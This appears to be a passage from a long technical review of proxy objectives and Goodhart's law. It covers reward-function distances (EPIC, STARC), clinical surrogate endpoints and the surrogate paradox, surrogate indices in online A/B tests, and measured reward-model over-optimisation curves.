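|---|---|---|
| True reward itself | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 |
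| Comparisons of behaviour | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states only | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 |

The pattern held when they moved the wall, although the distances came from the original maze.

### STARC and a different standard for regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that a proxy can fail completely despite a small EPIC distance from the true reward. Suppose a chatbot gives polite or blunt replies. G gives +1 for a polite reply and −1 for a blunt one, and M does the reverse. Both rewards also add 100 points if the user's next question is easy and subtract 100 if it is hard, and the chatbot can't influence how hard the question is. This shared part dominates the correlation, as differences between prompts do. If all four combinations have equal weight, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01, but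 the policy that maximizes M is to always reply bluntly, which gives the lowest possible G.

Gleave's bound is still correct here, but it is relative to the size of the reward function, and a loss of 2 points per reply is small when typical rewards are around 100. Skalse and colleagues instead measure the loss relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy. That gap is also 2 points per reply, so the loss is the largest possible. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way, in any environment. It gives no lower bound either, because some rewards that order policies identically in every environment have an EPIC distance above zero.

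The second standard seems right for choosing a policy in a known environment, since points that no policy can win or lose don't affect the choice. EPIC compares rewards more broadly, across environments. In an environment where polite replies did affect the next question, the 200 points at stake would matter far more than the 2 points for tone, and the two rewards would agree on nearly everything important.

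STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances for one environment. The steps resemble EPIC's:

1. Replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy, let V(s) be its average future reward from state s, and use the average of M(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that can actually follow.
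2. Divide the result by its size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the chatbot example, the first step averages over the next question and removes the 100 points. This leaves only the +1 and −1 for tone, which have opposite signs in the two rewards, so the distance is as large as it can be.

The main theorem has two halves. Take any STARC distance d and any change from policy π₁ to policy π₂ that doesn't lower the average of M. Then

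loss of G ≤ U · (best average of G − worst average of G) · d

for some constant U. Conversely, some such change loses at least L times the same product, for another constant L above zero. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The lower bound also makes the unhackability theorem quantitative, since any distance above zero comes with a change of policy that loses a proportionate share of the true reward.

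In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, modestly higher than EPIC's 0.778. Estimating the distance from samples in a larger task worked less well. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero, and the estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but the size of a single estimate was not very informative.

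### How much weight should answer C get?

For a single choice, the first two steps reduce to subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. EPIC and the corresponding STARC distance then both equal √((1 − ρ)/2), and only the weights on the answers are left to choose.

With equal weights, the means are 0.633 for G and 0.58 for M. Subtracting them and multiplying by convenient constants gives

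G: (8, −1, −7) and M: (2, −5, 3).

The products of matching entries are 16, 5 and −21, which sum to zero, so the two vectors are perpendicular. The correlation is therefore 0 and the distance is 0.71. Weighting the entries by the reference policy's probabilities gives a correlation of 0.94, an angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of 0.18.

Both numbers are legitimate STARC distances, and the theorem holds for both. They differ in the constant U. If g and m are the standardised rewards and the change from π₁ to π₂ doesn't lower M, then

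loss of g ≤ Σ (g − m)(π₁ − π₂),

because the part of the sum that involves m can only reduce the loss. The inequality behind the chi-squared bound limits this sum to 2d · √(1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two smallest weights or, with equal weights, any two. Dividing by the range of g gives the multiplier in the table. The third row assumes that C has a weight of one in a million and that A and B share the rest equally.

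| Weight of C | Correlation | Distance d | Largest loss, as a share of G's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 0.71 | 2.0 × d |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.18 | 6.2 × d |
| One in a million | 0.99999 | 0.0018 | 600 × d |

Changing from A to C loses the whole range of G in every row, and the bound allows for this loss because the last column is always a little over 1. But a reader who saw only a distance of 0.0018 would think the proxy was nearly perfect. The guarantee covers all policies whatever the weights, but a small distance guarantees very little when the weights are very uneven.

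### Low training error with high regret

The same arithmetic applies to the error that developers watch while training a reward model. Suppose M is on the same scale as G, and let ε be the average size of M − G on the training data. M can rank C above A only if its errors on the two answers add up to at least 0.5, the true gap between them. The average error is smallest when all of it is on C, because C makes up only 1% of the data. So ε = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 is enough to make C the top answer.

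If the average error ε is below 0.005, the policy that maximises M must choose A. The best straight-line prediction of G from M has an average error of 0.012, which is small compared with G's standard deviation of 0.15 but still above this threshold. Low training error guarantees low regret when the data cover every answer, but how low the error must be depends on how rare the rarest harmful answer is. In general, the regret is at most ε divided by the smallest probability of any answer. If C made up one answer in a million, the threshold would be 0.0000005, and no test set of realistic size could confirm an error that low.

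Gleave and colleagues built a case of this kind, called Mirage, for their maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.02 when the coverage comes from a policy that moves at random, and 0.00005 when it comes from an expert policy, which never goes near the spot. A policy trained on Mirage has a true return of −30.4, about as bad as the return from the worst learned reward. Mixing random and expert behaviour raises the distance to 0.40, because the mixture often gets round the wall and then wanders. Better coverage exposed the fault, but the researchers had put it there themselves and knew where to look.

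With regularised training, such as training with a KL penalty, the rarity of C gives some protection against it. Suppose M is exactly right for A and B but gives C a score of 1.0, and C has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. Maximising M without a penalty still leads to C every time. With a penalty of weight λ, training multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.1/λ), since C scores 0.1 higher. At λ = 0.01 this factor is about 22,000, and the chatbot gives C 4% of the time, with a regret of 0.02. At λ = 0.005 the factor is 485 million, and it gives C 99.9% of the time. The penalty makes accuracy on the training data relevant again, but the protection weakens exponentially as λ falls, and low training error does not show at what λ it fails.

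### The geometry of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses a STARC distance, the angle between the proxy and true rewards, to explain why optimising a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward is a direction in this space. An optimiser that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each further face turns it further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows with optimisation pressure. A smaller angle makes a harmful turn less likely.

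For the three answers, the possible policies form a triangle with the corners "always A", "always B" and "always C". Along the steepest path from the reference policy, probability moves from B to A and C in a 2:3 ratio. The average of G stays at 0.748 here because the rewards are perpendicular. When B's probability reaches zero, A has 70% and C has 30%. The path then turns along the edge towards C, and the average of G drops to 0.4.

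Training with a KL penalty ends at the same corner, but average G first rises to 0.88, because this training multiplies probabilities and C starts at only 1%. The angle alone therefore doesn't determine whether a training method will produce an initial improvement, and the geometric account is a rougher guide to chatbots than to the small environments the researchers developed it for.

The normalised drop height measures how far the true reward falls from its peak during optimisation to its final value, on a scale where the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. For the KL-penalised chatbot, the drop is 0.96. The true reward also rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 simulations, which used grids, random environments and branching trees, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. These proxies were made by blending the true reward with a random one, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate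 of how often carefully designed proxies fail.

The paper also derives a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. A step that raises the proxy may lower the true reward once the angle between the step and the proxy's direction exceeds 90° − θ. The developer can check this without seeing G, by stopping at the first step where

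proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · (size of M),

with distance measured between occupancy measures and the size of M taken after removing the part that no policy can affect. In the triangle, the edge towards C makes an angle of 83.4 degrees with the proxy's direction. The rule stops there for every θ above 6.6 degrees. A developer would carry on to C only by believing that the equal-weight correlation was above 0.993.

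In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most of them would still rise. If the actual angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. This is a serious weakness because many of the failures people associate with Goodhart's law involve proxies that are more than slightly inaccurate. In the cobra story, for example, an angle estimated before the breeding began would have been far too small.

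### Both rewards have to be known

Calculating any of these distances requires values of G as well as M. This is easy in a simulator, where the researchers wrote the true reward themselves, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group of similar ones, since different methods arrived at them. But reward models trained on the same raters' judgements could easily share a fault, such as overrating confident answers, and comparing them would not reveal it.

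If people can judge a sample of individual cases, an analyst can use these gold labels to estimate a distance, but must choose how to weight the cases. Equal weights are reasonable for three answers, but almost all possible strings of text are gibberish, so an equally weighted distance would mostly measure how well the reward model scores gibberish. Weights from the reference policy miss the rare answers that optimisation finds. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible cases, but the analyst must then decide which cases are plausible before knowing what the new policy will do.

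The distances are more useful in theory, where the true reward doesn't have to be known. Skalse and Abate study programs that infer a person's reward function from behaviour, using an assumed model of how people choose. They use a STARC distance to define when the inferred reward is close enough to the true one, and find that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For deployed systems, Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing the policy itself before release.

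## How do clinical trials and online experiments test whether a proxy predicts effects?

Comparing two reward functions requires values of G for cases that nobody has tried. Medical researchers test proxies more directly, by treating patients and measuring the effects on both M and G. Their proxies, called surrogate endpoints, are quickly measured outcomes, such as blood pressure, used in place of the outcomes that matter to patients, such as strokes. A surrogate endpoint is useful if a treatment's effect on M predicts its effect on G. A heart trial in the late 1980s showed that M can fail this test even when it predicts G very well among people who all receive the same treatment.

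### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death, and doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths. Each patient first took one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) while researchers recorded their heartbeat. Only patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed went on to the main comparison (75% of the first 2,309), so everyone in it had already improved on the proxy. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

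In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and found, "to its surprise", that encainide and flecainide were doing harm (editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). The researchers stopped both drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to a summary of the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Much of the excess came from arrhythmia. In the interim data, 33 of 730 patients on the drugs had died of arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine alone, and its organisers tried to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

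Extra heartbeats predicted death in patients who took no drug, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove the danger, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

Surrogate endpoints remain common because trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive. Pardo and colleagues report that 55 of the 83 cancer drugs approved in the United States between 2009 and 2014 relied on at least one. They cite a review in which only 11 of 89 studies found a correlation of 0.85 or more between the surrogate and the clinical outcome. They also mention bevacizumab, which was approved for metastatic breast cancer based on a surrogate but later lost that approval because further trials did not confirm a survival benefit.

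### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he called M a valid surrogate if a test for "no effect of treatment on M" is also a valid test for "no effect of treatment on G". He wrote his conditions for survival times, using the hazard rate λ(t), the risk of the event at time t for someone who has not yet had it. With Z for the treatment, they are:

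- M predicts the outcome: λ(t | M) ≠ λ(t).
- M captures the whole effect of treatment: λ(t | M, Z) = λ(t | M).
- Any change that the treatment makes to M also changes the average risk.

Researchers who apply the criteria usually also check that the treatment affects both M and G. The equation in the middle is the demanding condition, because it requires that a patient's treatment give no further information about G once we know the patient's M. Pardo and colleagues write this as a chain, Z → M → G, with no other path from treatment to outcome.

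No trial can confirm that equation. An analyst can look for a remaining effect of treatment after accounting for M, but may fail to detect one because the trial is small. The criteria also give only a yes or no answer, but a developer or regulator would like to know how good the surrogate is.

### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Freedman and colleagues turned Prentice's equation into a number in 1992. Let β₁ be the estimated effect of treatment on G, and β₂ the effect that remains after adding M to the regression. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

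(β₁ − β₂) / β₁.

The proportion of the treatment effect explained by M equals 1 if no effect remains after adjusting for M, and 0 if the adjustment changes nothing. Despite its name, it is not a true proportion, because it can exceed 1. Suppose a drug saves 3 patients in 100 by raising M and kills 2 in 100 by another route. Then the total effect is β₁ = 1 life saved per 100 patients, the effect after adjusting for M is β₂ = −2, and the proportion explained is 300%.

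The ratio is also very unstable, because treatment effects are often small compared with their standard errors. If β₁ is 2 with a standard error of 1, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96. Even if we knew that the part acting through M was exactly 1, the ratio could be anything from 25% to 2,500%. *Individual-level surrogacy of MRI lesions for disease severity in RRMS* (Buchka, Havla and colleagues, 2025) cites two influential estimates of the ratio for multiple sclerosis, with brain lesions as the surrogate for relapses: 0.53 (interval 0.28 to 1.01) and 0.80 (interval 0.34 to 1.86). In the paper's own data from ten trials, the estimates ranged from −0.12 to 0.58.

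Later versions drop the regression model. Wang, Parast and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimal Use of Surrogate Markers to Improve Power*, convert M into a prediction g(M) of the outcome, chosen so that the effect on g(M) is as close as possible to the effect on G without exceeding it. They then compare a new trial's chance of detecting an effect on g(M) with its chance of detecting an effect on G. The chance can be higher for g(M). For example, if the effect on g(M) is 80% of the effect on G but g(M) varies only half as much between patients, a trial with a 52% chance of detecting the effect on G would have an 89% chance of detecting the effect on g(M). The comparison is meaningful only if the relation between M and G is the same in the new trial, which data from a single trial cannot establish.

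### Association between patients and between trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues therefore combined many trials. For patient j in trial i, they wrote

M = mᵢ + αᵢ Z + e and G = gᵢ + βᵢ Z + f.

Here αᵢ and βᵢ are the effects of the treatment in trial i on the proxy and on the objective, and e and f are the patient's deviations from the average. The individual-level association is the squared correlation between e and f. The trial-level association is the squared correlation between αᵢ and βᵢ across trials, which is the share of the variation in effects on the objective that the effects on the proxy explain.

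These equations do not link the two measures. The deviations e and f reflect differences between patients, such as age and how ill they were at the start, while the effects αᵢ and βᵢ reflect what the treatments do. Among patients with an infection, for example, a high temperature may go with a slow recovery. A drug that only lowers temperature will improve M without treating the infection, while an antibiotic will do both. Temperature and recovery could therefore be strongly associated across patients even though the treatments' effects on temperature poorly predict their effects on recovery.

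A proxy can also predict individual outcomes badly but treatment effects well. A single blood-pressure reading is noisy and may be a poor predictor of whether one patient will have a stroke. Averaging over thousands of patients removes nearly all the noise, and the average change in blood pressure could still predict how many strokes a drug prevents.

The three-answer example has a high individual-level association and no trial-level association. Between answers drawn from the reference policy, M explains 88% of the variance in G. Now treat each change of policy as a trial, and run three of them:

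| Change from the reference policy | Effect on M | Effect on G |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | +0.068 | +0.152 |
| Always B | −0.072 | −0.148 |
| Always C | +0.088 | −0.348 |

The correlation between the two columns of effects is zero. But if every past experiment had only moved probability between A and B, the effects would lie on a straight line and the trial-level association would be perfect. The trial-level association, too, holds only for a particular population, here one of interventions, and a drug with a new mechanism may not belong to it.

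Trial-level association is also hard to estimate, because each trial supplies only one data point. Ensor and Weir simulated surrogates with a true trial-level association of 0.90. With five trials of 60 patients each, the typical 95% interval ran from 0.40 to nearly 1. With 30 trials of 300 patients each (9,000 patients in all), it still ran from 0.67 to 0.96.

Weir and Taylor describe a more practical summary, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on M that lets us conclude there is an effect on G. If past trials suggest that the effect on G is half the effect on M, give or take 1, then a new drug must raise M by more than 2 for us to conclude that it raises G. When the effects on M and G are weakly related across trials, the threshold is high, and may be higher than any drug achieves.

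### The likelihood reduction factor

The squared correlations above suit continuous, roughly normal outcomes. For deaths, relapse counts or grades of disability, researchers had to define them differently each time. The coefficient that Alonso and Molenberghs based on mutual information has the same meaning for every type of outcome. To estimate it, the analyst fits two models of G, both including treatment and only one including M. The deviance D is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding M, and for N patients

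likelihood reduction factor = 1 − exp(−D/N).

Here D/(2N) estimates the mutual information between M and G, given treatment, so ordinary regression software can calculate it. If adding M to the model raises the log-likelihood by 60 in a trial of 500 patients, D is 120, the mutual information is 0.12 nats and the factor is 0.21. The same formula works at the trial level, where N is the number of trials and the models predict the treatment effect on G in each trial with and without using the effect on M.

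Dividing the deviance by the number of patients, N, separates the strength of a relation from the evidence that it exists. With 5,000 patients, a deviance of 10 gives a p-value below 0.002, but the likelihood reduction factor is only 0.002. Buchka and colleagues complain that multiple sclerosis researchers often treat significant p-values or odds ratios as proof that scans predict the course of a patient's disease.

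Buchka and colleagues calculated the factor from ten randomised trials with up to 5,673 patients. The surrogates were the number and total volume of lesions on MRI scans, and the outcomes were relapses and a standard disability score. In most cases the scans explained less than a fifth of the uncertainty about a patient's outcome. Only two trials gave values above 0.2, both for lesion volume and disability: 0.21 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.26) and 0.28 (0.23 to 0.34). Yet 3 of 13 combinations of surrogate and outcome met all of Prentice's criteria when these were applied to data totalled over the whole trial. Guidelines recommend these scans for monitoring patients, and 67% of American neurologists in a survey that Buchka and colleagues cite followed the advice to switch treatment after two or more new lesions.

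Suppose 20% of patients have a bad scan, and 63% of them go on to do badly, compared with 10% of the others. Many people would call this a useful test. Buchka and colleagues put its likelihood reduction factor at about 0.30. A direct calculation gives 0.21, or 0.33 after correcting for the maximum value possible with a yes-or-no outcome.

The low values call for caution. The study measured only association between patients, so lesions could still be a good surrogate for comparing drugs across trials. The factor also depends on how often the researchers measure. In Buchka and colleagues' simulation model, the same relation gives 0.05 with one visit, 0.20 with four and 0.52 with thirteen, although M is no more informative at any visit. According to Buchka and colleagues, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care regards values below 0.50 in oncology as clinically irrelevant,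 but a fixed cut-off can't be a fair way to judge trials with different schedules.

### How strong must the association be?

In guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises that a patient-level association is not enough, especially if it comes from a single trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts "fully validated" surrogates for ordinary approval and "reasonably likely" ones for accelerated approval, but has not published what statistical evidence either status requires. Researchers therefore choose their own thresholds.

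Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, tested an influential set of criteria that a research team had used to support a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate is minimal residual disease, which is whether a sensitive test still finds cancer cells after treatment. For full validation, one of two estimates of trial-level R² must exceed 0.8 and neither may be below 0.7. The odds ratio between surrogate and survival, which measures their association across individual patients, must exceed 3, and the confidence intervals must meet further requirements. For "reasonably likely" status, a significant odds ratio above 3 is enough.

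Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials with known associations and counted how often the surrogate passed. An odds ratio of 1 means the surrogate and the outcome are unrelated across patients.

| True trial-level R² | True odds ratio | Passed as fully validated | Passed as reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 5.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.30 | 7 | 3.4% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 26.1% | 100% |
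| 0.95 | 1 | 48.8% | 96.5% |
| 0.95 | 7 | 74.5% | 100% |

The lower standard accepted almost every surrogate, even one with no association across patients and a weak one across trials, because the estimated odds ratio was far too high. When the true odds ratio was 1, the average estimate was about 5.6, well above the threshold. Ge and colleagues suggest that timing explains part of the overestimate, since patients who live longer are also more likely to count as responders.

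In eleven real myeloma trials, the two estimates of trial-level R² were 0.68 and 0.69, each with an interval from 0.28 to 0.89, and the odds ratio was 4.37. By the rules above, the surrogate fails full validation but passes as reasonably likely. The surrogate may still be good, but passing is weak evidence of that, because almost everything in the simulation passed by the same criterion.

The stricter standard rejected about a quarter of the surrogates with a true R² of 0.95 and an odds ratio of 7, but that figure is less reliable. Ge and colleagues conclude that more and larger trials improve the estimates, yet in their averaged results the relative error of the trial-level R² roughly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.67, when trials grew from 300 to 1,000 patients. Error that grows with more data suggests a problem in the fitting procedure, so the rejections may be due to the software as much as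 the criteria.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise M, M can be positively related to G, and the treatment can still lower G. Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named this the surrogate paradox in 2007. In the following invented trial, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo:

| | Patients with good M | Survivors among them | Patients with poor M | Survivors among them | All survivors |
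|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 42 (70%) | 78 |
| Drug | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 70 |

The drug doubles the number of patients with a good M. In both groups, patients with a good M survive more often. Someone who knew only the placebo group's survival rates would predict 0.9 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 86 survivors on the drug, 8 more than on placebo, but there are actually 8 fewer.

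The obvious explanation is that the drug has a harmful side effect, but the same table can arise without one. Divide the patients by what their M would be with and without the drug, and suppose the drug never makes M worse. The last two columns give the number of survivors without and with the drug under two explanations:

| Patients | Number | Drug harms by another route | Drug acts only through M |
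|---|---|---|---|
| Good M either way | 40 | 36 → 30 | 36 → 36 |
| Good M only with the drug | 40 | 28 → 30 | 32 → 24 |
| Poor M either way | 20 | 14 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| All | 100 | 78 → 70 | 78 → 70 |

In the column for a separate harmful route, patients whose M the drug improves do slightly better, and everyone else does worse. In that case, a different drug that raised M without the side effect might save lives. If the drug acts only through M, raising M kills people, and M correlates with survival only because the healthiest patients have a good M with or without the drug. The trial's data fit both explanations exactly, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug.

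Tyler VanderWeele (2013) identified these two causes, a separate harmful path and a common cause of M and G, along with a third. The third is that a treatment may raise M in many people who gain nothing from a higher M and lower it in a few who needed M to be high.

The example also shows the limits of a well-known alternative to Prentice's criteria. In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed comparing outcomes among patients whose M would be the same with or without treatment. If the treatment does not change G for these patients, M is a "principal surrogate". A drug that acts only through M meets this condition, yet the drug in the example still harms patients. Prentice's equation does rule out this surrogate, since patients with the same M survive at different rates in the two groups. That difference appears even if the drug acts only through M, so it is not evidence of a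 second path.

Three conditions together exclude the paradox. Knowlton and Parast (2025), in *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information*, state them with ν₁(s) and ν₀(s) for the average G among treated and untreated patients with M = s:

- Both ν₁(s) and ν₀(s) rise with s.
- For every level s, treatment makes it at least as likely that M exceeds s.
- At every s, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: ν₁(s) ≥ ν₀(s).

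The proof takes two steps. The treated patients' average G is the average of ν₁ over their values of M. Replacing ν₁ with ν₀ cannot raise this average, under the condition that treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same M. Replacing the treated patients' values of M with the untreated patients' cannot raise it either, because ν₀ rises with s and treatment shifts M upwards. This gives the untreated patients' average G. In the invented trial, the average would go from 70 to 86 to 78. The first step fails there because it raises the average.

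An analyst can check these conditions in an earlier trial that measured G, but not in the new trial, which uses the surrogate to avoid measuring G. Knowlton and Parast also need ν₀ to be the same in both trials, and they call their assumptions about what carries over between trials "strong" and "untestable". If all of this holds, they can use the earlier trial's untreated patients to predict G for both groups in the new trial, and the estimated benefit is never larger than the true one. In the invented trial, however, this "conservative" estimate would be +8 when the true effect is −8.

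Using the earlier trial's treated patients to predict outcomes for the new trial's treated patients would not solve the problem, because if M were unrelated to G, this method would return the old drug's benefit for any new drug, even an inactive one. Knowlton and Parast limit the problem by using M only for the kinds of patients in whom it has proved a strong surrogate and measuring G for the rest.

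### A dispute over ranks

Many trials are too small for any of these methods. Layla Parast and colleagues had earlier proposed a rank-based test that needs few assumptions. Let U_G be the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient has a higher G than a randomly chosen untreated one, and define U_M the same way for M. They accept M as a surrogate if the data show that U_G − U_M is below a small threshold.

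*A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation* (Carlotti and Parast, 2026) shows that this difference can be large even for a perfect surrogate. Suppose half of the patients smoke, smoking greatly lowers M but doesn't affect G, and the treatment raises M and G by the same large amount for everyone. A treated patient then almost always has a higher G than an untreated one, so U_G is close to 1. But in a quarter of the pairs, only the treated patient smokes, and the untreated patient has the higher M. U_M is therefore about 0.75, and the difference is about 0.25.

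One recommended method compares each patient's outcome with the same patient's outcome under the other treatment, which gives a difference of zero here. Since nobody can observe both outcomes, the method uses a statistical model to estimate the missing one. It has more statistical power and can account for factors such as smoking, but it relies on the model's assumptions and loses the simplicity that made ranks attractive.

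A more basic weakness is that a single trial gives only one effect on M and one on G, and a drug can easily affect two unrelated outcomes to the same degree. The rank test is also one-sided, so it accepts a surrogate that responds much more than the outcome does. In the invented trial, U_G is 0.46 and U_M is 0.70, counting ties as half. The drug kills patients, yet the difference of −0.24 would pass any positive threshold unless the analyst first required evidence that the drug improves G.

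### The surrogate index in online experiments

Online companies run far more experiments than medical researchers do. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users a new version of its service and compares them with users of the old one. It usually wants to know whether people will still be customers months later, but it has to decide within weeks.

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang addressed this problem in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), which combines many short-term measures into one. From historical data the analyst estimates

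index = E[G | M₁, M₂, …, Mₖ, X],

the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term measures M₁ to Mₖ and background characteristics X. In the new experiment, the difference in average index between the two groups is the estimate of the long-term effect. It is correct under three assumptions:

- The experiment assigns people to the two versions at random.
- The treatment affects G only in ways that the short-term measures capture, so that G doesn't depend on treatment once we know them and X.
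- The relation between the short-term measures and G is the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

The company controls random assignment. The requirement that the measures capture the whole effect is the same as Prentice's equation. Using many measures makes it more plausible because each one may cover a path that the others miss, but the index still fails if the treatment opens a new path. With M as the only measure and the placebo group as historical data, the index for the invented drug trial is 0.9 or 0.7, and it predicts the false gain of 8 survivors.

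Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They used employment in the first year and a half as the short-term measures and estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those of an estimate made directly from the long-term data.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from a 14-day index with those from effects measured after 63 days, for 1,098 versions of the service. The conclusions agreed in about 95% of cases, but the index identified only 65% to 79% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results.

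The lower figures are more informative, because most changes to a mature service have no detectable effect. If 100 of 1,000 versions should be launched, a rule that never launches anything agrees with the long-term results 90% of the time. The Netflix test was also relatively easy, because the short-term measures were early values of the long-term metric itself and 63 days is not very long. The test did not measure whether the 63-day metric tracks what the company or its users ultimately want.

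### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with hundreds of finished experiments can also look for the metric whose effects best predicted the long-term effects. This is the trial-level approach with much more data, but effects in online experiments are often tiny compared with the noise, and the noise can make M and G look related. The same users supply both measures, so if chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, both rise together. Suppose the true effects on M and G are unrelated across experiments, M and G have a correlation of 0.9 across users, and noise contributes four times as much variance to the estimated effects on each as the true effects do. The estimated effects then have a correlation of 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. An analyst who didn't correct for noise would wrongly conclude that effects on M predict effects on G, because the correlation comes entirely from differences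 between users.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, first remove this noise statistically, then look for the combination of metrics whose estimated effect in a new experiment will correlate best with the true long-term effect. The best combination depends on the size of the new experiment.

Which metric is the better proxy can depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose the true effects on metric P have a correlation of 0.9 with the true long-term effects, while those on metric Q have a correlation of only 0.6. In a small experiment, let the noise variance be 4 times the variance of the true effects for P and a quarter of it for Q. The correlation between the measured effect and the true long-term effect is then 0.9/√5 = 0.40 for P and 0.6/√1.25 = 0.54 for Q, so Q is the better proxy. With 20 times as many users, the noise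 variance is 20 times smaller and the correlations become 0.82 for P and 0.60 for Q, so P is better.

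## What has been measured when AI systems are trained or scored on proxies?

Companies that run many online experiments can compare a proxy with the long-term outcome each time an experiment ends. Chatbot developers can't do this as cheaply, because measuring small differences in quality takes many human judgements. Much of the research on over-optimisation, in which further optimisation raises M but lowers G, therefore replaces human judges with a large reward model.

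### Over-optimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their true objective was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, counting the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons and kept a tenth of the data for testing. They then used each small model as a proxy, optimised a chatbot against it by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout.

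Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The average gain in gold score, in standard deviations, closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, a little calculus puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If the curves hold, a developer who goes somewhat too far loses part of the gain but still has a better chatbot than at the start.

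Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Neither curve can hold for every d, though. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, and both curves eventually fall without limit, while the average true value in the three-answer example levels off at 0.4.

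If M and G were jointly normal, the true gain from best-of-n would be at most ρ√2 · d, which never declines as d grows. The β term is therefore a departure from that case. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal effect, since optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They link α to the regressional effect, because the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d and α measures how much of that growth is real.

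Larger reward models had a smaller β, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed with their size. The comparison of chatbots covered only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

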